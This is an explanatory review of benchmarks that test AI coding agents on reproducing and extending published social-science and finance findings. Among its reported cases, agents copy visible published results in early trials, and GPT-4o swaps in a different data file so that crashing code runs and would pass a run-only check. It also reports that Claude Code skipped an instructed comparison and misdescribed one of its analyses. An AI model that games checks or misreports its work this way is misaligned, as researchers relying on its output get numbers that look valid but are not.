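| Every coefficient in the main regression tables matched | 237 | 2 were largely, 9 partially and 3 not reproducible |

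Xu and Yang traced the problems in eight of the last 14 papers to the original authors' materials, such as a missing data file, a corrupt one, or missing code for one of the models. In only one of these eight, the code ran but produced numbers that differed from the published ones. Four more papers had problems due to limits of the workflow, mostly because it could not safely reconstruct how the authors had transformed their estimates after the regression. Of the other two, one had code that kept crashing after producing valid estimates, and one had output that Xu and Yang could not clearly link to the main table.

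Xu and Yang report that the workflow's success rate on a separate set of political science studies rose from about 63% in the first version to 92.5% as its list of repairs grew. Most of that gain came from simply checking the paper's PDF for the location of the package before searching for it. They developed and measured these improvements on the same studies, so the rate on new studies could be lower.

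### Separating the agent from the package

When an agent fails to reproduce a result, either the agent or the paper's data and code may be at fault. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tries to rule out problems with the data and code in its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench. The benchmark draws on papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, found by searching for 13 topics such as misinformation and inequality. It excludes papers without usable data and code, and those whose code did not regenerate at least two figures or tables from the main text.

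The developers then ran the code for the remaining 54 papers three times each and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They dropped one question, for example, because the runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. They wrote two to seven tasks per paper, 221 in all. The answer is a number in 89 tasks, and 87 involve reading a plot, for example to find which measure has the largest coefficient. For ten tasks, the right answer is "No Data" because the package lacks the necessary files. The developers also removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the packages and blocked web searches.

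Under these conditions, Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 93.4% on tasks and 78.0% on whole papers, while Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% and 35.8%. These are the scores given earlier, averaged over three runs. Claude Code always produced an answer, but Codex sometimes failed to because of missing libraries, fixed paths, outdated commands and the other faults described above. On Stata packages, Codex failed to answer 38.9% of tasks.

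However, the two agents had different instructions. Codex had averaged only 47.2% with Claude Code's prompt, so the developers gave it a longer one that required it to write a new script for each paper and translate Stata code into R. Codex therefore had to use the approach that succeeded less often in Nadgir and colleagues' comparison, and for Stata papers it partly had to re-implement the analysis. The longer prompt did raise its score, so rewriting worked better than its earlier approach. But because the instructions differed, the 31-point gap between the agents does not measure only the difference in the models' ability to rerun code.

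Codex's paper-level score was more than twice what independent errors would give, and code that never ran explains only part of this. With those failures excluded, Codex got 75.5% of tasks and 49.2% of papers right, whereas independent errors would give about 32% of papers. The number of tasks per paper varied from two to seven, but allowing for this could raise that prediction to at most about 39%. Codex's wrong answers must therefore have clustered even when its code ran. A likely reason is that it wrote one script per paper, so a mistake in preparing the data would spoil every answer that depended on it. Fixing one such mistake could recover several tasks. The clustering also means that the 221 tasks provide less information about Codex than 221 unrelated tasks would.

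GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 62.1% here, scored 97.4% in Nadgir and colleagues' test. Their packages came from a platform that requires a working environment, and none contained Stata. The agent was free to run the original code and could see the papers' titles and authors. When the developers of SocSci-Repro-Bench removed such details from CORE-Bench's 28 social-science papers, the share of papers reproduced entirely correctly fell from 100% to 69% for Codex and from 100% to 81% for Claude Code.

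### What a reproduction rate measures

A high score on these tests shows that an agent can repair research software and run an analysis unchanged. The ten "No Data" tasks also test whether the agent reports that a result cannot be computed. Both agents got all ten right without the paper, but did worse when they had it, including its published numbers.

Xu and Yang fully reproduced 237 of 251 papers (94.4%), but that rate depends on the papers as much as on the workflow. They list substantial repairs to ten papers, not counting the routine replacement of hard-coded file paths, and nine of the ten then reproduced in full. Without those nine, the rate would still have been 91% (228 of 251). Most of the packages were sound to begin with, and all three journals had adopted pre-publication code checks. In 2015, the *American Journal of Political Science* began sending accepted papers' files to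 an outside institute for checking.

The same workflow fully reproduced 29.6% of quantitative papers from before the three journals adopted their transparency rules and 79.8% of those from afterwards, with both shares weighted to represent everything the journals published. Most of the difference came from older papers that had no package. An agent with the same skill would probably score lower in a field where nobody runs the code before publication. The 94.4% also leaves out figures, standard errors and studies that need very long computations.

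Re-execution also repeats any mistake in the original code. Hu and colleagues cite a study of housing discrimination by Christensen and Timmins, whose code gave the same race value to people recorded as "white" and people recorded as "other". Correcting this changed the main findings significantly.

REPRO-Bench is harder partly because it asks agents to notice such errors. The system in *PaperRepro* gave the right rating to 14% of papers whose code had minor errors that left the findings intact, compared with 56% of papers that reproduced fully. That system used GPT-4o. Newer models may well be better at spotting errors, but a score for rerunning code doesn't measure that ability.

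## Rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description

When a benchmark withholds the original code, the agent has to write its own from a prose description, which never covers everything the code does. The political scientist might write only that she controls for unemployment, but her code uses a specific column, which might hold the average for the year or the figure for the month of the election. An agent that reruns her code keeps all such decisions, while one that has only her description must make them again, sometimes without noticing, as when it uses a statistical library's default settings.

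### A forerunner in machine learning

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in machine learning. In *PaperBench*, agents had to rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading conference, without looking at the authors' code. Each agent had to write a program that would regenerate the paper's results on a fresh computer. The team worked with an author of each paper to write checklists with 8,316 items in all, and a language model marked each item as passed or failed. Some items require only that the code for an experiment exists or has run, so an agent can earn points without matching any results.

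The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. A cheaper version of the test grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on that version, but its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), so code that looked right often failed to reproduce the results.

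Those scores are now out of date. In 2026 Qwen, a Chinese AI developer, listed 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But agents still rarely rebuild a whole study in harder tests. In *PAPERBENCHX*, which has 93 tasks from 12 research areas, the best of ten agents earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks.

Because papers leave out details, Starace and colleagues collected clarifications from the original authors and gave them to the agents. The social-science tests below had no such clarifications, so the scores partly reflect how clearly the papers describe their methods.

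### Forty-eight papers without their code

Kohler and colleagues started from 109 papers that the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, had examined. The network had perfectly reproduced 59 of them with the authors' code. Kohler's team excluded five of these because they had no usable data and six because the team's software could not extract any tables, which left 48 papers from economics and political science journals. These 48 papers contain 222 tables with 14,214 numbers, of which 5,149 are regression coefficients.

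In verified papers, people have already reproduced the published numbers from the authors' code and data, so a mismatch can't be blamed on numbers that the code and data don't produce. A paper can still pass this check if it describes its code inaccurately. Papers that pass may also have clearer methods sections than most.

The agent gets the data, a description of the methods and blank copies of the results tables. A language model reads the complete PDF and writes the description, including how the authors constructed their variables. The model is instructed to leave out all results, and the team checks its descriptions of the tables for stray numerals. A separate step converts each published table into a grid, records what kind of number each cell holds, and saves the values for grading. It then copies the grid without the values and significance stars.

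The agent works in a folder that contains only these materials. It explores the data, then writes one Python script for each table. Each script must compute the missing numbers and fill them in. The team audited the logs for agents that had gone outside the folder. A program compares the completed grid with the saved one, cell by cell, under the rules for grades and standard errors described earlier.

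Writing in Python makes the task harder, because none of the original authors had used it. Of the 48 papers, 27 used Stata and 13 used R, and the average package had more than 5,000 lines of code. A method that takes one command in Stata may have no ready-made equivalent in Python, or may have one with different defaults. One study used a specialized R function for mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as a change in what voters believe about a politician. According to a language model that compared the agents' code with the authors', all seven agents used something else, such as a difference between group averages or a pair of ordinary regressions.

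The empty grids also remove a clue that human checkers rely on. Someone rebuilding the newspaper table from the published paper can see that column 2 has 398 towns, and can revise the sample definition until their count matches. Kohler and colleagues blank the number of observations along with everything else, so an agent that ends up with 401 towns can't tell that it has three too many. They had good reason to do this, since in early trials agents that could see the results often copied them.

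### How close the agents came

The seven agents combined four models with four scaffolds. Of the coefficients produced by the best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, 91% had the published sign and over 80% were within 1.96 published standard errors of the original. The weakest, GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent, got 75% of the signs right. Every agent had more than half of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors. The strongest agents also matched more than 40% of their coefficients exactly after rounding, a high share for code written without seeing the original.

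These percentages exclude coefficients left blank. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode filled in 86% of the coefficients, so its share of correct signs falls from 91% to about 78% if blanks count as failures.

Agents did less well on whole tables. No agent averaged an A on more than about a quarter of its tables, or an A or B on more than about 60%. For whole papers, the highest shares were about a fifth for an A and 63% for an A or B. A table's grade also depends on its standard errors, sample sizes and other statistics, and getting the direction of an effect right earns little credit if the size is wrong.

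The agents did better on tables of descriptive statistics, such as averages, than on regression tables. Main results, robustness checks and tests of mechanisms were about equally hard for them. They also did better on political science papers than on economics papers, and on papers with R code than on those with Stata or MATLAB code. But the sample is too selective to support conclusions about disciplines or programming languages.

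Changing the scaffold mattered as much as changing the model. GPT-5.4 had both the highest and the lowest sign agreement in the experiment, 16 percentage points apart, depending on the scaffold. It filled in 84% of the standard errors in OpenCode and 57% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold in which the model works mainly through typed commands.

One possible reason is effort. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents, many of them to read files. It also took longer, cost more and used many more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Kohler and colleagues tested how far token use explains the grades, which they put on a scale from 0 to 5, across 333 runs. Among runs on the same paper, those in which the agent wrote twice as many tokens scored 0.17 points higher on average. After they also accounted for which agent was used,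 the difference fell to 0.10 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. At that rate, an agent would have to write 16 times as many tokens to gain 0.4 points, less than half a letter grade.

The same comparison suggests that the scaffold itself affects scores. With the paper and the number of tokens held constant, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode. These results don't show that using more tokens would improve an agent's score, because the agents chose how much to write and may have written more when they ran into problems. *PAPERBENCHX* also found that more interaction did not necessarily improve results.

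### The same agent on the same paper

Kohler and colleagues also had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, attempt 20 of the papers three times each. For more than 80% of the tables, an agent's best and worst grades were at most one letter apart. Individual coefficients were much less stable, with 25% to 32% of the paired estimates differing by more than 1.96 published standard errors between runs.

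These differences seem to arise because the agents settled many questions one way in one run and another way in the next. A fixed misunderstanding of the paper cannot explain them, because it would make an agent's runs agree with each other even where they disagreed with the published table. Table grades hide this variation because they average over many cells.

The team then tested how much the wording of the description matters. For ten papers, they replaced the structured description, which gives a formula for each column of each table, with ordinary prose like that in a good methods section. Paper grades fell by about a third of a letter on average, and the coefficients hardly changed. Both effects are within the ordinary variation between runs. In both versions, the agents had the empty tables, whose row and column labels reveal a good deal about which variables belong where. Ten papers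 are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the formulas seem to help less than one might expect. The agents probably lacked details that neither version contained.

### One study at five levels of information

Alizadeh and colleagues looked for those details in a single study. Brady and Finnigan (2014) asked whether immigration undermines public support for social policy, and found no general effect. They used the 1996 and 2006 rounds of the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries the same questions, to estimate how measures such as the foreign-born share of the population relate to views on whether government should provide benefits such as jobs, pensions and health care. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, had to reproduce 72 coefficients from two of the study's tables.

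The agents tried this under five conditions, each with more information than the last. The right-hand column shows how often they got both the direction of the effect and the number of significance stars right.

| Condition | What the agent had | Claude Code / Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No Model | The task, the data and definitions of the variables | 68.6% / 77.8% |
| Model | Also the regression specification | 92.5% / 97.8% |
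| Model + Results | Also the published tables | Above 91% for both |
| Model + Results + Code | Also the authors' Stata code | All but one misprinted cell |
| Full Access | The whole package, the paper and the web | All but one misprinted cell |

The agents could therefore recover most of the study's qualitative findings without being told which regression to run, and nearly all of them when they were told. Both agents reproduced every odds ratio and z-score when they had the code, but without it Claude Code almost never got the significance stars, odds ratio and z-score all correct to the paper's three decimal places.

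Codex did better than Claude Code without the original code, but its results are hard to interpret. With only the methods, it matched all three statistics in 1.1% of cells. The 39.4% reported earlier comes from the condition in which it could also see the published tables. An agent that can see the published results can keep adjusting its code until it matches them, which Kohler and colleagues prevent by blanking the tables. However, seeing the tables did not help Codex match more odds ratios (58.1% without them, 56.9% with them). A z-score also depends on how the analyst calculates the standard error, so the tables may have helped Codex mainly with that.

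Individual runs also varied widely around the average. With the published tables available, two of five Codex runs reproduced at least 95.8% of the odds ratios and z-scores. A third got 72.2% of the odds ratios, and the other two got almost nothing exactly right. A few early decisions could explain this spread. All 72 coefficients come from the same merged survey file, so a different decision about whom to include in it can change every number in both tables.

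In one respect, the experiment was easier than working from the paper alone, because even in the first three conditions the instructions contained details that appear in neither the paper nor its online supplement. They gave the name of the column that holds each survey question and the numeric codes for categories such as part-time work and unemployment. They also explained how to convert the 1996 country codes into those used in 2006. The immigration figures came from the year before each survey, as in the original study, and Alizadeh and colleagues had already matched them to the surveys.

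### Four choices missing from the paper

Alizadeh and colleagues examined the cells that agents kept failing to reproduce and found four choices that appeared only in the original authors' Stata code.

The first concerns household income. The 1996 survey file records an income of 999,996 for some people who gave no answer. An agent that overlooks this code treats them as extremely rich. If nine people earn 30,000 and one did not answer, the average comes out at about 127,000. An agent that spots the code still has to decide whether to drop these people or fill in a typical income, and both are common practice.

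The second is self-employment among people who do not work. A retired person is not self-employed, so an analyst might record "no". Another analyst could just as reasonably decide the question doesn't apply and record the answer as missing. The choice matters because regression software usually drops anyone with a missing value, so recording the answer as missing would remove retired people from a study of attitudes to pensions.

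The third is education. The 1996 survey has seven categories and the 2006 survey has six, while the paper uses three: less than secondary, secondary, and university or above. Whoever rebuilds the analysis has to decide where the in-between cases go. For example, a person who left university without a degree could reasonably belong in either of the upper two groups.

The last is the choice of reference country. A regression with a separate term for each country has to leave one country out, and the other countries' terms then measure differences from it. This choice should change the country terms but not the immigration coefficients. It could still affect the immigration coefficients indirectly if some variables overlap so closely that the software has to drop one, and which one it drops depends on their order.

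An invented example shows how much the second choice could matter. Suppose country A has more immigrants than country B. The odds of support are the number of people who support a policy divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is A's odds divided by B's.

| | Support in A | Support in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people dropped | 300 of 500 | 325 of 500 | 0.808 |
| Retired people kept | 450 of 700 | 475 of 700 | 0.853 |

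Neither analyst has made a mistake. Both find slightly lower support in the country with more immigrants, and neither difference is statistically significant, so they would draw the same conclusion. But the two odds ratios differ in the second decimal place, so one of them would not meet a rule that requires agreement to three decimals.

If income, self-employment and education each have just two defensible treatments, there are eight possible versions of the data, only one of which the original study used. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 between runs for the same outcome. They conclude that the remaining errors reflect gaps in the original study's documentation more than limits of the agents. The agents' perfect scores with the code at least partly support this, because they show that the data can produce the published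 numbers and that the agents can run the right analysis when they have it. But an agent with the code doesn't have to construct the variables itself, so those scores are little evidence of how well it can do that.

### What a re-implementation score combines

Kohler and colleagues found similar gaps in their 48 papers, and in some of their examples two agents filled the same gap differently. One paper did not explain how its data recorded party membership. Claude Code took the code 100 to mean Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode took it to be 200, as in the original analysis. Claude Code's table got a C and the other agent's got a B. In another paper, the agents had to work out from survey answer codes who supported the Democrats. Claude Code chose A1 and A2 and got a D, while the other agent chose A4 and A5, as in the original analysis, and got a B. A third paper reported an F-statistic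 without naming the version. Claude Code used the version its Python library provided, while the other agent coded by hand the version that Stata had reported.

Some of these differences probably reflect skill rather than luck. An agent can often work out what a party code means by looking up a politician whose party it knows, and reading more files, as GPT-5.4 did in OpenCode, makes this more likely. Knowing which F-statistic economists usually report also takes expertise. But an agent can only guess whether Brady and Finnigan counted retired people as not self-employed, because the data fit both readings.

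A rough formula separates the three influences on the score. Let *p* be the probability that an agent makes no mistakes of its own, and suppose that the paper leaves *m* choices open, with *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ equally plausible readings. Then

probability of an exact match = *p* / (*k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₘ)

An agent's chance of matching a paper's result depends on both the agent and the number of choices the paper leaves open. An agent with a *p* of 95% would match a completely described paper 95% of the time. If the paper left three two-way choices open, the same agent would have to guess among eight readings and would match it only 12% of the time. A much less careful agent, with a *p* of 60%, would match five times as often as that if its testers gave it only completely described papers.

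In Kohler and colleagues' comparison of 333 runs, the paper an agent was working on and the number of tokens the agent wrote together account for 70% of the variation in grades. Adding the identity of the agent raises this to 77%. With 48 papers, a small part of the 70% would arise by chance. Papers differ not only in how clearly they are written but also in how difficult their methods are and whether their packages lack data, so the 70% doesn't show that clear writing explains most of the variation. A language model traced the individual discrepancies and attributed more of them to mismatches between the paper and its code than to any other cause, though its labels were often uncertain.

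Scores from different sets of papers are therefore not comparable, even if the match rule is the same. When several agents work on the same papers, as in Kohler and colleagues' experiment, the clarity of each paper's description affects them all, so their ranking is more informative than their scores. Repeating each run several times averages out some of the luck. These remedies don't show how well a competent person would do with the same description and empty tables, and neither experiment tested this. If experienced researchers also recovered only 60% of the tables to within a B, the agents would have little room to improve.

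The clarifications in PaperBench suggest another remedy. Testers could run each agent twice, once with only the paper's description and once also with the authors' answers to the questions it leaves open. The second score would measure the agent better, and the gap between the scores would measure how much the paper left out. For Brady and Finnigan's study, the second run might need answers to only four questions.

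## Testing a published claim on new data

Reproducing the newspaper study from its own files can show only that the estimate of −2.4 follows from those files. Testing whether turnout also falls after newspaper closures in other countries or later years requires data the political scientist did not use, such as data from the 2018 and 2022 elections.

The checker first has to find the data. The electoral commission publishes the 2022 results, but suppose the trade directory stopped appearing in 2020. An online register of news outlets could replace it, but the register also lists websites run from another city, so the checker has to decide whether a closure in the register is the same kind of event as a closure in the directory. The design may also need to change if the country held its 2022 municipal elections on the same day as a national election, because that probably raised turnout everywhere,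 and perhaps most in towns where few people had voted before.

The new result can differ from the published one even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose the new estimate is −0.9 with a standard error of 0.8. It is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so the claim fails under a rule that requires a significant effect in the same direction. But the new estimate differs from the published −2.4 by 1.5, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.0² + 0.8²), or about 1.3, so the two are compatible. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives −1.5 with a standard error of 0.6, which is significant. A careful checker might conclude that closures do reduce turnout, but by less than the first study suggested. Even −1.5 may overstate the effect if the first study was published partly because its estimate happened to be large.

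Tests on the original data use the published number as the answer key, but a test on new data needs a different key because the correct answer may be that the claim did not hold up.

### Claims that people had already retested

Nguyen and colleagues took their answer key from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, with the Center for Open Science. SCORE collected claims from papers in the social and behavioural sciences and coordinated teams of researchers who retested some of them. Each team registered its plan and success criterion in advance, ran the study on new data, and filed a report with its code.

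The ReplicatorBench benchmark uses 39 of these studies. In each, a single quantitative criterion determines whether the claim replicated, and the plan, data and code documentation are available. The human teams found the criterion met in 20 studies and unmet in 19. An agent therefore has to be able to report that a claim failed, which is never necessary in a benchmark like CORE-Bench, where every paper is known to reproduce. An agent that always gave the same verdict would be right about half the time. The near-even split is not an estimate of how often social-science findings replicate, because the benchmark excludes many SCORE replications that did not meet all of its requirements.

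The table shows how graders scored each stage and how four models performed in the team's own scaffold. In these runs, the agents had the human team's data and code, and translated any non-Python code into Python. GPT-4o judged the stages scored out of 100.

| Stage | Basis of the score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the original study's details | 24 facts, compared with experts' notes | 57.6 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
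| Find new data: at least one source | Links the human team had recorded | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Find new data: every source | Same | 2 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Plan the replication | 30 items, compared with the human plan | 77.5 | 69.2 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Run it | 10 yes-or-no checks on logs and outputs | 80.5 | 69.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Interpret the output | 13 items, compared with the human report | 82.3 | 87.0 | 94.5 | 91.3 |
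| Give a verdict | Same verdict as the human team | 24 of 39 | 19 of 39 | 26 of 39 | 30 of 39 |

The human annotators scored only 71.3 on extraction when the team compared each one's notes with those of the other two, so the models' extraction scores are better than they look. GPT-5-mini got 19 verdicts right, one fewer than if it had always answered "criteria met". GPT-5 did clearly better than that, but with 39 studies the 95% confidence interval around its 77% runs from about 62% to 87%, and it got only four more studies right than o3. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models are much better at rerunning code, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

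### Where the agents failed

The agents did worst at finding data. The team scored this stage only on the 19 observational studies whose new data are on the web. In most of the others, the human replicators had run a new experiment, which the agents could not do. GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 studies, but it did so by returning long lists of links, only about 7% of which were right. GPT-4o returned fewer wrong links, and about 22% of its links were right. Models built for web search did no better overall. The best of them, o3-deep-research, found at least one source for ten studies and every source for two.

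The difficulty of the search task depends on the grading, which is lenient in one way and strict in another. Where the human team had linked to a folder of county population totals, graders would also accept the front page of the Census Bureau's data site, although finding that page is much easier than finding the right file. An agent that found a different data set would get no credit, even if the data were equally good for testing the claim. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened.

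The verdict scores do not reflect these failed searches. If a test required the same data the human team used, and success at the two tasks were independent, GPT-5 would both find all the data and reach the right verdict about 12% of the time (3/19 × 30/39).

Running the analysis was much less of a problem. On the observational studies, GPT-4o's runs produced 193 errors, 124 of them from loading files or handling data types, while GPT-5's produced 38. But o3, which scored 95 for running the analyses and 94.5 for interpreting them, still disagreed with the human team about 13 of the 39 claims.

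One of GPT-4o's runs shows how this can happen. The human team's R script loaded a file called data_clean_5pct.rds and related trust in parliament to concern about immigration. GPT-4o translated the script into Python but didn't load any data, so the program crashed. GPT-4o then added a line that loaded data_clean.rds, a different file in the same folder. The program now ran, and would pass a check that only tests whether code runs, but its results came from the wrong data.

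Translation still helped on balance. GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 all ran more of the analyses successfully in Python than in the original language, where installation problems often stopped them. All three also agreed with the human verdicts more often. Without the human code, GPT-5 spent more time exploring the data and wrote better plans, but it agreed with the human verdicts less often.

### Extending a study of voting by mail

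An agent's own data search affected the estimates in an experiment that Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, made public on January 3, 2026. Hall had Claude Code extend a 2020 paper he wrote with Daniel Thompson, Jennifer Wu and Jesse Yoder. The original paper compared counties in California, Utah and Washington that began mailing a ballot to every voter at different times between 1996 and 2018. It found a modest rise in turnout and no meaningful advantage for either party. Claude Code reran the analysis, collected data up to 2024, and wrote a new paper in less than an hour with very little supervision.

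Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then redid the extension by hand, independently of Hall. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares the results. On the original data, Claude Code reproduced every coefficient in the two main tables. For some columns it used 1,998 observations, while the original paper reports 1,881. Straus also got 1,998. The counts probably differ because statistical programs vary in how they treat observations that are alone in their group.

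The extension needed three kinds of new data.

- **When each county switched.** In California, Claude Code used the date on which a county adopted the Voter's Choice Act, as the original authors had. It got 29 of 30 counties right. It recorded Imperial County as having adopted the law by 2024, when the county did so only in 2025. Straus had first made the same mistake, because the state's website is unclear.
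- **How many people could vote.** Straus found no errors in the figures for citizens of voting age.
- **Election results.** Claude Code missed the 2020 and 2024 races for governor in Utah and Washington, and the 2024 Senate race in both states. It also left out California's 2021 recall election, which Straus chose to include. In Utah's 2022 Senate race it counted Evan McMullin, an independent, as a Democrat, while Straus left the race out.

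Claude Code had 349 of the 611 new county results that Straus used, or 57%. Where both had a result, their figures for vote share and turnout were almost identical, with correlations above 0.999. Claude Code calculated turnout only for presidential elections, which departed from the original definition and excluded 2022.

These gaps changed the estimates very little. The table gives the estimated effect of voting by mail in percentage points. All the models control for permanent differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state in a given election. The models with trends also allow each county to have its own straight or curved trend over time.

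| | Original, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, same definition | Straus, universal mail ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share, no trends | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Democratic vote share, linear trends | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Democratic vote share, curved trends | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout, no trends | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Turnout, linear trends | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
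| Turnout, curved trends | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The missing races mattered so little partly because every county in Utah and Washington voted by mail after 2018. Those races could help estimate trends, but they added no new comparison between counties with and without universal mail ballots.

The last column reflects a more serious problem with how Claude Code decided which counties had universal mail voting. It kept using adoption of the Voter's Choice Act, but California guaranteed every voter a mail ballot for the 2020 election during the pandemic and later made this permanent, so counties that had not adopted the Act mailed ballots to everyone too. Straus tried both Claude Code's definition and one that counts every California county from 2020. With curved trends, the estimated effect on vote share was 0.4 points under the first and 0.9 under the second. That difference is about five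 times the 0.1-point difference between Claude Code's estimate and his under the same definition. Under the second definition, every county in the three states had universal mail ballots after 2018, so the later elections provide no direct test of the claim.

Both extensions also pool old and new elections. Of the 2,609 observations in Straus's vote-share models, 1,998 come from the original study, so the estimates would stay fairly close to the published ones even if the new elections looked quite different. Hall instructed Claude Code to compare the two periods, but it never did. When Straus ran the comparison, the estimated effect on turnout, with linear trends, was 2.3 points up to 2018 and then fell by 2.2 points to almost nothing. This is roughly what we would expect if the later comparison is between counties that all mailed ballots to everyone. The effect on vote share, with curved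 trends, went from 0.9 to about −1.0, which is harder to explain.

Straus and Hall think Claude Code did "a remarkably good job" on the main extension, with the sort of slips a person might make. They rate its additional analyses much lower. It dropped the county trends that were central to the original paper, and ran a check without 2024 when the instructions suggested leaving out 2020. It also described one analysis as covering only Californian counties that eventually adopted the Act, although its code took extra steps to include others. Its records of data sources were too sparse to check easily. This single run on one paper is weak evidence of how often such problems occur, but it shows that an agent can get nearly all the new numbers right and still use a measure that no longer means what it used to.

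### Later data in finance

This kind of test is easier to repeat at scale in finance, because many papers draw on commercial databases that add new years in much the same format. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a study by Muravyev (2026) that used a language-model pipeline to rebuild the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals. The pipeline worked from the underlying databases instead of the authors' packages. It then re-estimated 1,005 of the results, about three-quarters, on data from after the original sample period.

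If a result is weaker in later years, the market may have changed, the original finding may have been a fluke, or the pipeline may have built a variable wrongly. Rebuilding the result for the original period first helps rule out a wrongly built variable. If the pipeline gets close to the published estimate, the same code is probably measuring the right thing in later years, provided that the database's definitions haven't changed.

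The first step, obtaining the data, is harder than it sounds. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents rebuild the data for finance papers that study natural experiments, which are events such as a rule change that affect some firms and not others for reasons outside the firms' control. Their agents faced the same problem of obtaining data, although the study did not test the papers' claims on later years. Of the 620 papers they considered in detail, 228 dropped out because the data were restricted, proprietary, collected by hand or not in the team's possession. Better searching would not have given the agents access to most of these data.

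The final sample has 324 papers. The agents had the authors' data for only eight, and for 77 they substituted another source for at least one input. Even when the source was the same, the agents used its 2026 version, which may contain corrections made since the authors downloaded theirs. Using each paper's own specification, the agents reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates, or 42%. A reproduced estimate had to have the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and a value close to the published one. The success rate was 46 percentage points higher when the agents had found the authors' data or code, but they found either for only 20 papers.

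The 42% reflects agents' mistakes, but also revised databases, substitute data and gaps in the papers' descriptions. Someone who ran the same code on later years without this first check could easily mistake the effect of any of these for a change in the world.

### Scoring a verdict on new data

Testing a published claim on new data requires an agent to look for suitable sources, notice when a variable's meaning has changed, and sometimes report that the claim did not hold up. Tests on the original data don't require these steps. The work is difficult to grade because two competent people can do all of it properly and still disagree.

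Suppose a human team and an agent test a true claim on separate samples, and each has an 80% chance of getting a significant result. They reach the same verdict with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An agent graded against the human team's verdict would therefore be marked wrong on about a third of true claims even if it made no mistakes. If a claim is false, each has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the claimed direction, and they agree 95% of the time. With equal numbers of true and false claims, an agent that made no mistakes would score about 82%.

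Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent the same data as the human team. Any bad luck in the sample then affects both, so a disagreement is more likely to mean that they analyzed the data differently. However, the verdict no longer depends on the agent's choice of data, and the test becomes a kind of re-execution or re-implementation with the human replication as its answer key. It measures whether the agent reaches the human team's verdict, not whether the original claim is true.

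Straus's method includes the agent's data in the test, but a person has to redo the whole job. It also revealed a problem that an answer key based on the original definitions would have missed. A benchmark comparing Claude Code's estimates with Straus's under the old definition would have found gaps of at most half a percentage point and probably given a good grade. Experts would need to grade the choice of data and definitions separately from the calculations and accept more than one good choice.

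## What human review does with the differences that remain

After a program has graded an agent's output, some numbers still differ from the published ones. These differences lower the agent's score, but the agent isn't always at fault. The grader may be wrong, in which case the score should be higher, or the paper may be wrong, in which case the agent has found an error that readers would want to know about. A person or another program has to work out the cause of each difference.

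### Six causes of a mismatch

Suppose an agent rebuilds the newspaper study and the grader reports −1.9, but the published value is −2.4. The table lists six possible explanations for the difference and the evidence that would confirm each.

| Cause | What might have happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent matched closures to the wrong election | Its instructions name the right election, and its code uses another |
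| Faulty extraction | The model that summarized the paper skipped a footnote on newspapers that went weekly | The footnote is in the paper but not in the agent's instructions |
| Underspecification | The paper never mentions newspapers that went weekly | The authors' code contains a rule for them |
| Missing data | The package has no town-level unemployment file, so the agent used regional figures | The authors' code loads a file that isn't in the package |
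| Mistake in the published paper | The political scientist copied −2.4 from an old draft | Her own code also returns −1.9 |
| Fault in the grader | The agent's table does contain −2.4, but the grader compared the wrong cell | The numbers agree when someone lines up the tables by hand |

Agents' own errors can be basic. In one of the studies Kohler and colleagues used, on voters' judgments of politicians, Codex with GPT-5.4 swapped two sets of experimental groups, so each set of columns in its table used the data meant for the other. In the experiment described in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), where many agents test the same hypotheses, one agent merged its data in a way that left an explanatory variable at zero for every observation.

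A faulty extraction affects every agent in a test like Kohler and colleagues', because the team summarizes each paper once and gives all the agents the same summary. Extraction problems also kept about 8% of the tables out of the analysis, so those tables are not among the differences.

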